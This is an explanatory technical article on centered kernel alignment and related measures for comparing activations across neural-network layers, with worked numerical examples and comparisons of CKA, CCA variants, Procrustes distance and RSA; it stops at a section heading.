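# Centered kernel alignment between distant layers: what similarity scores can and cannot show

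## What is compared when two parts of a network are compared

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of neural-network activations are, on a scale from 0 to 1, when both sets come from the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to the study of neural networks, though earlier work in machine learning had already defined the quantity. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. Researchers use it to compare two networks or two layers inside one network, including layers with dozens of others between them. The meaning of a score depends on which inputs are used and where in the network the activations are taken from.

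### Layers, blocks and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and produces a new list. The numbers in the new list are called activations, and each place in the list is a unit, which many papers call a neuron.

Convolutional networks are a common design for images. A convolutional layer applies a small filter, say 3 by 3 pixels, to every patch of the image, using the same weights each time. A 3 by 3 filter over a single input channel therefore needs only nine weights, however large the image is (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Each filter produces a grid with one activation per patch, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 grids, or channels.

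Adding layers to a network does not always improve it. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 34-layer network had an error of 28.54% on the validation images, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer network. They addressed this with skip connections, which add the input x of a block (a small group of layers) to the block's result, F(x). The output is y = F(x) + x, so the layers in the block have to learn only the difference between its input and output. With skip connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, while that of the 18-layer network barely changed, at 27.88%.

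The transformer, the design behind most present-day language models, has skip connections throughout. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Every block has two steps. In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel, each computing a weighted sum of information from different positions, with weights that depend on the vectors at those positions. In the feed-forward step, a small two-layer network processes each position separately. The original model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads that each worked on 64 numbers. Its feed-forward step widened each vector to 2,048 numbers and then narrowed it back to 512.

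Neither step replaces the vector at a position; each one adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for this running sum. After block l the stream at a given position holds

x_l = x_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_l

where x_0 is the token's starting vector, its embedding, and u_k is the update from block k, meaning everything that block added. In the account of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, an update is the sum of the outputs of the block's heads plus the output of its feed-forward step. The state after block 20 is thus the state after block 5 plus fifteen updates. Whatever a block has written stays in the stream unless a later block adds something that cancels it. The image networks of He and colleagues come close to this arrangement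 without quite matching it, because they apply a nonlinear function after each addition.

### One activation matrix per site

A site is any place in a network where a researcher records activations, such as the output of a layer or block, a single attention head, or the residual stream at one token position. To compare two sites, the researcher runs the same n inputs through the network and records each site's activations in an activation matrix, which has one row per input and one column per unit. Kornblith and colleagues write the two matrices as X, with n rows and p₁ columns, and Y, with n rows and p₂ columns. Row i corresponds to the same input in both.

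Where the activations form a grid, as in a convolutional layer, the researcher can flatten the grid into one long row. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) treats this as ordinary preprocessing. Pooling, which summarises over positions first, is an alternative. Suppose someone runs 1,000 photographs through the 34-layer network of He and colleagues. Its first group of blocks produces 64 channels of 56 × 56 positions, and its last group produces 512 channels of 7 × 7. After flattening, both activation matrices have 1,000 rows, but the early one has 200,704 columns and the late one has 25,088. There is no natural way to pair the columns of the two matrices.

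Even when two layers have the same width, their units do not generally correspond. Klabunde and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat the order of units in a layer as arbitrary. Shuffling the units, and the next layer's weights to match, does not change what the network computes. Unit 37 in one layer therefore has no special relation to unit 37 in another. The residual stream is a partial exception, since column 37 after block 20 is column 37 after block 5 plus whatever blocks 6 through 20 added. But its individual columns are not privileged either. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, together with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

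One solution is to fit a mapping from the units of one site to the units of the other. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare two people's brains, or a brain with a computer model, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, warn that such a mapping can be hard to establish and generally requires a separate set of data. They favour measuring the distance between every pair of inputs at each site separately, then comparing the two tables of distances. This requires no mapping between units because the rows and columns of both tables stand for the same inputs. Kornblith and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks, using similarities instead of distances.

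### A Gram matrix from three inputs

This example uses three photographs, of a cat, a dog and a truck, and two invented sites, A with two units and B with three. Each unit's values sum to zero across the photographs, because researchers normally subtract each unit's average before comparing sites.

| Input | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Dog | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Truck | −5, −1 | −4, −3, −1 |

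No column of B equals a column of A. Now compute the similarity of each pair of photographs as a dot product, which means multiplying two rows unit by unit and adding up the results. For the cat and the dog at site A this gives 3×2 + 0×1 = 6. At site B it gives 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 6. The other pairs agree as well, and both sites end up with the same table:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
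| Cat | 9 | 6 | −15 |
| Dog | 6 | 5 | −11 |
| Truck | −15 | −11 | 26 |

The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, has three rows and three columns because there are three inputs, and its size does not depend on the number of units. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two inputs depart from the average in broadly the same direction and negative when they depart in broadly opposite directions. The diagonal gives each input's squared distance from the average. At both sites, the cat and the dog lie on one side of the average and the truck lies far out on the other. B is A rotated in a space with one more dimension.

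A third site, C, has the values of A with the dog and the truck swapped: cat (3, 0), dog (−5, −1), truck (2, 1). Each column of C contains the same three numbers as the matching column of A, but the Gram matrix is quite different. Its entry for the cat and the truck is 6, while its entry for the cat and the dog is −15, and the two animals lie far apart at this site.

### How to read a similarity map

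Two Gram matrices still have to become one number. Linear CKA, in brief, treats each centred matrix as a long list of entries and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so that a score of 1 means the same pattern up to overall scale. A similarity map sets out these scores for every pair of sites. To the three sites above add a fourth, D, whose only unit is a copy of A's first unit (3, 2, −5). The map is then:

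| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.999 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.999 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.11 | 1 |

Published maps of the similarity scores within a network put the layers in order of depth along both edges and show the scores as colours. The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself, and the half above the diagonal mirrors the half below. Cells next to the diagonal compare neighbouring layers, and cells towards the two corners farthest from it compare early layers with late ones. If the colour fades steadily away from the diagonal, the arrangement of the inputs changes gradually with depth. A bright square on the diagonal marks a run of layers that all arrange the inputs in much the same way. In a map that compares two different networks, the diagonal has no guaranteed value, so readers look for the layer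 of one network that scores highest with a given layer of the other.

Some patterns in a similarity map come from the choice of where to record activations. When Kornblith and colleagues mapped a 62-layer convolutional network with skip connections, they got a regular grid of light and dark lines. The grid appeared because the map alternated between block outputs, recorded after the addition, which resembled one another, and activations from inside the blocks, which did not. Plotting the two kinds of activations separately removed the grid. The separate plots still showed that layers with feature maps of the same size were more alike than layers with feature maps of different sizes.

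### What a score may be asked to answer

People use a single score to answer at least three different questions. The narrowest is whether two sites arrange the inputs alike, which a comparison of Gram matrices measures directly. Site A arranges them like site B but not like site C.

Whether two sites carry the same usable information is a separate question. Information is usable if a simple readout, typically a linear classifier, can recover it. Toy sites A and C score only 0.14, yet at either site a straight line can separate any one of the three photographs from the other two. A and D score 0.999, but D has lost a distinction that A keeps. D's single unit puts the dog at 2, between the truck at −5 and the cat at 3, so no single threshold separates the dog from the other two. At site A the second unit does separate it, with 1 for the dog against 0 and −1. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out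 that two classes can be distinguishable under many different geometries, but that the geometry still matters for later processing, since inputs that lie close together are easy to group. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, likewise say that similarity methods leave open how to establish whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

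Similarity between two sites does not show that one uses what the other computed, because sites can resemble each other without any causal link. Kornblith and colleagues found close matches between corresponding layers of separately trained networks, which pass no signals to each other. Within a single transformer, every block has access to the residual stream but may not use everything written there. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can write to entirely separate sets of directions in the stream and never interact. To trace a connection, they multiply the matrix through which one layer writes by the matrix through which a later layer reads. The product of these weight matrices, which CKA does not use, describes how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads.

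Researchers hold three recurring views on how much a similarity score can support. The first, represented by Kornblith and colleagues, is that a similarity map reveals how a network is organised, including where added layers stop changing the representation. The second is that a raw score is an estimate that needs correction before it is interpreted. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) belongs to this line of work and gives error bounds for comparisons based on a sample of neurons. The third is that a similar arrangement of inputs does not establish that two sites or two networks affect the output in the same way. This view draws on the distinction Klabunde and colleagues make between representational and functional similarity.

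## How centered kernel alignment and related measures are computed

Linear CKA centres the columns of two activation matrices, X and Y, measures how similar their Gram matrices are, and normalises for the overall size of those Gram matrices.

### From centering to a score between 0 and 1

Centering subtracts each column's average over the inputs from that column. Without this step, a constant offset that carries no information about the inputs can dominate the similarity score. For example, two sites might have one unit each, with values (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs. The first unit separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, the second separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, and the cosine between the two Gram matrices is 0. Adding 10 to every value at both sites puts all entries of both Gram matrices between 81 and 121 and raises the cosine to 0.98. Centering brings it back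 to 0.

The centering matrix is H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is an n × n matrix of ones. Multiplying X by H centres its columns. If K is a Gram matrix computed from raw activations, HKH has the same effect. It subtracts the row and column averages from K and adds back the overall average.

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) compares two Gram matrices K and L. Kornblith and colleagues use the estimate

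HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In effect the formula multiplies the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is large when pairs of inputs that lie close together at one site also lie close together at the other.

When similarity is a dot product and the columns are already centred, there is a second way to reach the same total:

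tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The left side compares inputs, while the right side, the feature form, compares units by summing the squared dot products of every column of X with every column of Y. Because the columns have mean zero, each dot product divided by n − 1 is a covariance. Linear HSIC is therefore the sum of the squared covariances between all pairs of units, with one unit from each site.

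HSIC grows with the size of the activations. Doubling every value in X multiplies it by four. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the HSIC of each site with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

For the linear kernel this becomes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The score is at least 0 because its numerator is a sum of squares, and at most 1 because it is a cosine. The standard estimate of HSIC tends to be too high when there are few inputs. Debiased estimators remove most of this bias, but *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no estimator of CKA itself can be entirely unbiased.

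The feature form and the Gram form give the same number but can require very different amounts of computation and memory. For 1,000 photographs and two sites with 200,704 and 25,088 columns, as in the 34-layer image network described earlier, each Gram matrix has a million entries, while YᵀX has about five billion. For language models, YᵀX is usually the smaller matrix. Kornblith and colleagues compared transformer layers on 75,804 tokens, for which each Gram matrix has about 5.7 billion entries, while YᵀX for two sites of 512 units has 262,144.

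### A worked example with four inputs

The two units above are a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1), and [a, b] denotes a site that has both. At this site, the four inputs lie at the corners of a square. The dot products are a·a = 4, b·b = 4 and a·b = 0.

First compare [a, b] with the site [a], which has lost the second unit. Between the sites, the dot products are a·a = 4 and b·a = 0, and their squares add up to 16. Within [a, b] the squared dot products add up to 32, whose square root is 5.66. Within [a] the norm is 4. So

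CKA = 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71

The site [a] keeps half the variance of [a, b] and one of its two distinctions, yet the linear CKA between them is 0.71. If one site has m uncorrelated units of equal variance and another keeps only k of them, linear CKA is √(k/m), so keeping one unit in four gives a score of 0.5. The score is therefore not the percentage of a representation that two sites share.

The next comparison is between [a, b] and [2a, b]. Doubling the first unit turns the square into a rectangle but preserves every distinction between inputs. The squared dot products between the sites are 8² + 4² = 80, and the norms are 5.66 and 16.49, so CKA is 80 / 93.3 = 0.86. Stretching the first unit by a factor of 10 instead of 2 lowers the score to 0.714. As the factor grows, the score approaches 0.707, which is also the score when b is deleted. The score alone therefore cannot show whether b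 is absent from a site or just small.

### Why directions of large variance dominate

A third way of writing linear CKA makes this behaviour explicit. The Gram matrix XXᵀ has eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the n inputs, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variance that site X has along that pattern. Let v₁, v₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, … be the same quantities for YYᵀ. Then, as Kornblith and colleagues show,

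CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The term (uᵢ·vⱼ)² measures how closely two patterns match, from 0 to 1, and the formula multiplies it by the variances of both patterns. A shared pattern with ten times the variance of another at both sites therefore counts a hundred times as much.

For [a, b] and [2a, b], the patterns are the same at both sites. The eigenvalues are 4 and 4 at the first site and 16 and 4 at the second. The numerator is 4 × 16 + 4 × 4 = 80, as before, four fifths of which comes from a. The same formula explains the score of 0.999 between sites A and D in the example with three photographs. Site A has eigenvalues of 39.3 and 0.7, and D's single unit lies almost entirely along the larger pattern. The squares of A's eigenvalues are about 1,545 and 0.5, so losing the smaller pattern hardly affects the score.

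Because of the imbalance, linear CKA can be high even when two sites differ a lot. Suppose each site has one direction with variance 100 and fifty directions with variance 1. The sites share the large direction exactly, but none of the small directions at one site overlaps with any at the other. A third of the variance at each site is then not shared, yet linear CKA is 10,000 / 10,050 = 0.995.

Large variance can also lower a score. Adding a unit 10b to the site [a] leaves a unchanged, but CKA between [a] and [a, 10b] is only 0.01. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the more general result that adding strong noise spread over many units to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers linear CKA to the order of √(k/P) or below, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number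 of inputs. With two dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(k/P) is about 0.04.

In trained networks, the directions with large eigenvalues are often the ones that agree. Kornblith and colleagues took two networks trained from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the eigenvectors of one network's Gram matrix by the Gram matrix of the other. If the two matrices were identical, this would only scale each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. This held approximately for the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and failed for the rest. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA between two such networks reflects agreement in far fewer dimensions than either layer has.

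### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

A kernel is a function that returns the similarity of two inputs. The dot product is one choice. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, uses distance instead:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

With the RBF kernel, the similarity between two inputs is 1 if they are identical, 0.61 if they are one bandwidth σ apart, and 0.01 if they are three bandwidths apart, so a small σ restricts the comparison to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs at each site, so that rescaling a site does not change the result. They found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar scores in most of their experiments, and used the linear one by default.

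Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* (2022), proved that the two must converge. When σ is large, the exponent is small, and exp(−u) is close to 1 − u. Each entry of the Gram matrix is then roughly

1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²)

Centering removes the 1, because it is the same in every entry. The squared distance expands to ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ. The first term is constant along each row and the second is constant down each column, so centering removes them too. This leaves xᵢ·xⱼ / σ², the linear Gram matrix times a constant, and the normalisation in CKA cancels the constant. The leftover error shrinks in proportion to 1/σ², so doubling a large bandwidth cuts the bound on the gap to a quarter.

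The proof depends on centering, and Alvarez gives a counterexample for the uncentered case. One site represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other represents them as (1, 0) and (1, 1). Two inputs have only one distance between them at each site, so dividing by the median distance makes it 1 at both. The uncentered RBF score is therefore 1 at every bandwidth, while the uncentered linear score is 3/√14, or about 0.80.

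The bandwidth at which RBF CKA becomes nearly linear depends on the data. Alvarez defines the eccentricity ρ of a site as its largest distance between inputs divided by its median distance, and uses the larger of the two sites' values when comparing them. If the bandwidth σ is measured in median distances and is at least ρ/2, RBF and linear CKA differ by at most a constant times (ρ/σ)². *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and kernel PCA* (2026) likewise treats ρ as the approximate bandwidth at which near-linear behaviour begins. In high-dimensional data, the distances between inputs tend to be nearly equal, which brings ρ close to 1. The RBF kernel then needs a bandwidth below the median distance to pick up something the linear kernel misses.

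If σ is too far below the median distance, the RBF score can be misleadingly high. For [a, b] and [2a, b], where ρ is 1.41, linear CKA is 0.857. The RBF score is 0.856 with σ at the median distance and 0.87 at half the median, but it rises to 0.999 at a fifth of the median. With σ that small, almost every input has a similarity near zero with every other input, so both Gram matrices are close to the identity and the score would be near 1 for almost any two sites in which no inputs coincide.

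Between these extremes, the bandwidth can decide the result. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, compared 1,000 points on a Swiss roll with 1,000 points on an S-shaped curve. Each shape can be unrolled into the other without tearing. With the median bandwidth, this matching pair had a lower CKA score than pairs in which they had distorted the S-curve until its structure disappeared. A smaller bandwidth corrected the order. They point out that published results with an untuned RBF kernel may share the limits of linear CKA, so agreement between the two kernels at the median bandwidth is weak evidence that nonlinear structure is absent.

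### Where the formula came from

Statisticians had linear centered kernel alignment decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues equate it with the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and with Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951.

The kernel version grew out of work on choosing kernels for learning algorithms. In 2002, Cristianini and colleagues proposed kernel-target alignment, which measures how well a kernel's Gram matrix matches a target such as the pattern of class labels. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh later added a centering step. Kornblith and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the target with a second network layer.

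Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005 as a test of statistical independence. With a universal kernel, such as the RBF kernel, a true HSIC of zero implies that the two sets of variables are independent. With a linear kernel, it implies only that no unit at one site covaries with any unit at the other. For example, if one unit has values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs and another has their squares, 1, 0 and 1, their linear CKA is exactly 0, although the first determines the second. Kornblith and colleagues stress that HSIC does not estimate mutual information, so a larger value does not measure how much information two sites share.

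### Which changes leave the score alone

Rotating the activations at a site multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix U, for which UUᵀ = I. The new Gram matrix is XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so linear CKA does not change. Reflections and reorderings of the units are also orthogonal transformations, so they don't change it either. Multiplying all the activations at a site by one positive number rescales the Gram matrix, but the normalisation cancels the factor. Centering removes any constant added to a unit. Rescaling one unit on its own does change the score, as in the step from [a, b] to [2a, b].

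Whether these are the right properties depends on what should count as the same representation. Reordering the units, at least, should not change the score. Kornblith and colleagues justify invariance to rotations in general by arguing that, when the initial random weights have no preferred direction, a network trained on rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths as one trained on the originals. Klabunde and colleagues note that this invariance would be wrong for word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".

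Some researchers want a similarity measure to be unaffected by every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and shrink others. Klabunde and colleagues attribute this position to Raghu and co-workers, who argued that a following linear layer can undo any such map. If the activations change from X to XA and the next layer's weights change from W to A⁻¹W, the product is still XW, so the network's output is unchanged.

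Kornblith and colleagues prove the following theorem. Let X and Y be two n × p activation matrices of rank n, which requires at least as many units as inputs. Suppose that a measure s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible matrix A. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. The measure therefore gives all such activation matrices the same score against any given Z.

The n rows of X are independent, so X can be extended with p − n further rows to an invertible p × p matrix X′. Y can be extended in the same way to Y′. If A = X′⁻¹Y′, then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows give XA = Y. Since A is invertible, the measure cannot distinguish X from Y.

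The three photographs show this effect with only two units, because centred columns have at most n − 1 independent directions for n inputs. Site C is site A with the dog and the truck swapped, and linear CKA between them is only 0.14. But subtracting seven times A's second unit from its first, then reversing the sign of the second, gives exactly C. The dog's (2, 1), for instance, becomes (−5, −1). This map is invertible, so any measure that is unaffected by invertible maps must score A and C as identical.

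Real layers are often wide enough for this to matter. If a layer has 200,704 activations per photograph, such a measure needs more than 200,704 photographs to distinguish it from any other layer of full rank. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are images in the training set. The theorem does not apply when inputs far outnumber units, as in a comparison of a few hundred units on tens of thousands of tokens.

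The case against the stronger requirement then depends on whether variance is informative, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that it is. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, at least in linear models, and separately trained networks develop similar large components. Methods for transferring artistic style between images also rely on distances between activations, which are determined mostly by the large components. A measure that disregards variance gives the same score whether two networks match only in their largest components or only in their smallest. These arguments show that variance is informative, but Raghu and co-workers' reply still applies to any single trained network, because later weights can amplify a low-variance direction as easily as a high-variance one.

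A similarity measure that is unaffected by both rotations and separate rescalings of each unit is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. This is because any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by separate rescalings of the axes and another rotation or reflection. Mutual information is also unaffected by nonlinear invertible functions. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so it can't be used to tell layers apart.

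### Measures based on regression and correlation

The older alternatives to CKA differ from it mainly in how much weight they give to variance. Linear regression predicts each unit of X as a weighted sum of the units of Y. Its score, R², is the fraction of X's variance that the best prediction reproduces. The score depends on which site is the predictor. The site [a, b] predicts [a] perfectly, but [a] explains only half the variance of [a, b]. Stretching or squashing the predicting site doesn't change the score, because the fitted weights compensate.

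Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows this compensation on both sides. It finds a weighted sum of the units of X and a weighted sum of the units of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the narrower site has dimensions. The score is the average of these canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … or of their squares. Between [a, b] and [2a, b] both correlations are 1, so CCA gives 1 where CKA gives 0.86. CCA also gives 1 for [a, b] and [a], because the average covers only the dimensions of the narrower site. CCA ignores variance completely, and the theorem above applies to it.

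In terms of eigenvectors, mean squared CCA is Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² divided by the width of the narrower site. The sum is the numerator of CKA without the eigenvalues. For the two sites that shared one direction of variance 100 and differed in fifty of variance 1, mean squared CCA is 1/51, or 0.02. Regression gives 0.67, the shared direction's fraction of the variance, and CKA gives 0.995. Kornblith and colleagues show that canonical ridge, a penalised form of CCA, connects all three measures. With no penalty on large weights, it is CCA. As the penalty on both sites grows, it approaches linear CKA, given a suitable normalisation. Penalising only one site leads to regression.

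Two variants of CCA partly account for variance. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each site to its principal components, the directions of largest variance, and keeps enough of them to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. In [10a, b], for example, the first feature has 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA discards b. SVCCA then averages the canonical correlations between the remaining components of the two sites, and all the remaining directions count equally however much their variances differ.

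Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

The weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute dot products between the i-th canonical variable of X and each original unit of X. A correlation therefore counts more if the units of X vary strongly along its canonical variable. The weights don't depend on the variance of Y, so exchanging X and Y can change the score. If the formula used squared dot products and squared correlations instead, the score would equal R² from linear regression.

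### Measures based on alignment, distances and neighbours

Procrustes distance rotates one site onto the other and measures what still does not fit:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊)

where Q is a rotation or reflection and ‖·‖₊, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squares of those same singular values, which is why CKA leans more heavily on the largest directions. Procrustes distance does not depend on the orientation of either site, but in its basic form it does depend on scale. From [a, b] it is 2 to both [a] and [2a, b]. Dividing each site by its norm first and taking the cosine, ‖XᵀY‖₊ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖), separates the two cases at 0.71 and 0.95.

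Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a family of methods from neuroscience. Like CKA, it compares tables of relations between inputs. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace this idea to Shepard and Chipman's 1970 work on "second-order isomorphism" between sets of similarities. A researcher picks one function to compare inputs within a site and another to compare the resulting tables. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the version Kriegeskorte and co-workers proposed in 2008 used Pearson correlation for the first step and Spearman rank correlation for the second. A rank correlation depends only on which pairs of inputs are closer than others, not on how much closer they are. RSA also leaves out the diagonal of each table, which linear CKA includes.

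RSA and CKA come together under particular choices. As the proof about large bandwidths showed, centering turns squared distances into dot products, apart from a constant factor. *Centered Kernel Distance* makes use of this link. The distance it studies is the square root of

HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L)

and it is proportional to the distance between centred tables of squared distances, as an RSA study could compute them. CKA turns the same HSIC terms into a cosine. Unlike CKA, the distance changes when one site is rescaled. It also has a practical reading, which the paper credits to Harvey and colleagues: it is the average difference between the signals that linear readouts would decode from the two sites over random tasks.

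The table sets out the scores for the four-input example. The RSA row uses Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation.

| Measure | [a, b] and [a] | [a, b] and [2a, b] | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.86 | Rotation and overall scale |
| Procrustes, as a cosine | 0.71 | 0.95 | Rotation and overall scale |
| RSA | 0.50 | 0.87 | Everything but the order of the distances |
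| Regression, predicting [a, b] | 0.50 | 1 | Variance at the predicting site |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | Variance at both sites |
| SVCCA | 1 | 1 | Small directions, and relative variance among the rest |
| PWCCA, weighted by the second site | 1 | 1 | Variance at the other site |

Nearest-neighbour measures ignore the large distances that dominate most of the other scores. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, takes each input's k nearest neighbours at both sites, divides the number of neighbours the two lists share by the number that appear in either, and averages this ratio over inputs. With k = 1, the sites [2a, b] and [10a, b] score 1, because inputs 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours at both sites, and so are inputs 3 and 4. The gap between the two pairs is five times larger at the second site, but this doesn't affect the score.

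CKNNA uses the CKA formula but limits its sums to pairs of inputs that are among the k nearest neighbours at both sites. If k is large enough to include every pair, it becomes ordinary CKA. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used CKNNA to measure how much further training on a new task had changed a language model. They recorded activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the task, and compared models with similar accuracy on that task. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training on example answers. These scores describe local neighbourhoods, and linear CKA scores on the same activations could be quite different.

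The number of neighbours, k, is another setting to choose. Islam and colleagues placed 500 points on five concentric rings, merged the rings one at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the stages in the right order. SVCCA and CKA with the median bandwidth failed. A version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours succeeded only when k was small. Their own measure, which also fixes the total similarity that each input can have with its neighbours, succeeded at every k they tried.

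That test favours measures of local structure, and the results on trained networks were more mixed. They used a benchmark of six tests, one of which checks whether similarity within a network falls as the distance between layers grows. Their measure ranked best on image models, ordinary CKA ranked best on the language models BERT and ALBERT, and several local measures performed about equally well on networks that process graphs.

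## The case for reading similarity maps as a guide to a network's organisation

Researchers who read similarity maps as a guide to a network's organisation point out that maps made with CKA usually recover the organisation when it is already known. They also point to previously unknown features of networks that researchers found using maps and then confirmed by other means.

### Finding the same layer in another network

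Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on a case with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights. If training builds up features in the same order every time, the fourth layer of one copy should resemble the fourth layer of another copy more than it resembles the third or the fifth. For each layer of each copy, they found the most similar layer in every other copy and counted how often it was at the same depth. They left out the final output layer, so there were nine candidates and random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

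Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA. The average canonical correlation was right in 1.4% of cases, far below chance, so its errors must have been systematic. One likely cause is layer width, because the more units a layer has, the more closely CCA can fit another layer to it, whatever the two represent.

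Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the normalisation, scored 22.2%. The normalisation therefore accounts for most of CKA's success on this test. Without it, a layer with large activations tends to get the highest score against any other layer.

The same test on transformers gave a less one-sided result. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English-to-German translation models and compared the 12 attention and feed-forward steps of their encoders. Every measure did much better than chance, which is about 8% here, but linear CKA was not the best, and its accuracy depended on where in each step they recorded the activations.

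| Measure | Image networks (%) | Transformers, output of each step (%) | Transformers, residual stream after each step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
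| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |

In the residual stream, linear CKA picked the wrong step about a quarter of the time, while CCA was wrong about one time in twenty. This is plausibly because each step adds only a little to the stream, so neighbouring states share nearly all of their large components, and the small components that distinguish them hardly affect linear CKA. The 99.3% result is strong evidence about convolutional networks, but it doesn't apply to every site in a transformer.

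The test also depends only on the ranking of scores, so a measure could pass it for uninteresting reasons. Late layers might match just because they group the images by class. To check this, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA within each class, and the averages were close to the scores on all the images. The architecture alone might also make corresponding layers similar, but trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other, so training accounts for a good part of the match.

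Maps between networks of different designs were easy to interpret. When Kornblith and colleagues compared a shallow network with a deeper one, the extra layers appeared to fall between the shallow network's layers rather than after them. Wide networks were more similar to each other than narrow ones were, and their early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than their late layers did. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, had similar early layers but different late ones. This would be expected if early layers detect general features such as edges and late layers are specific to the task.

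### A network with too many layers

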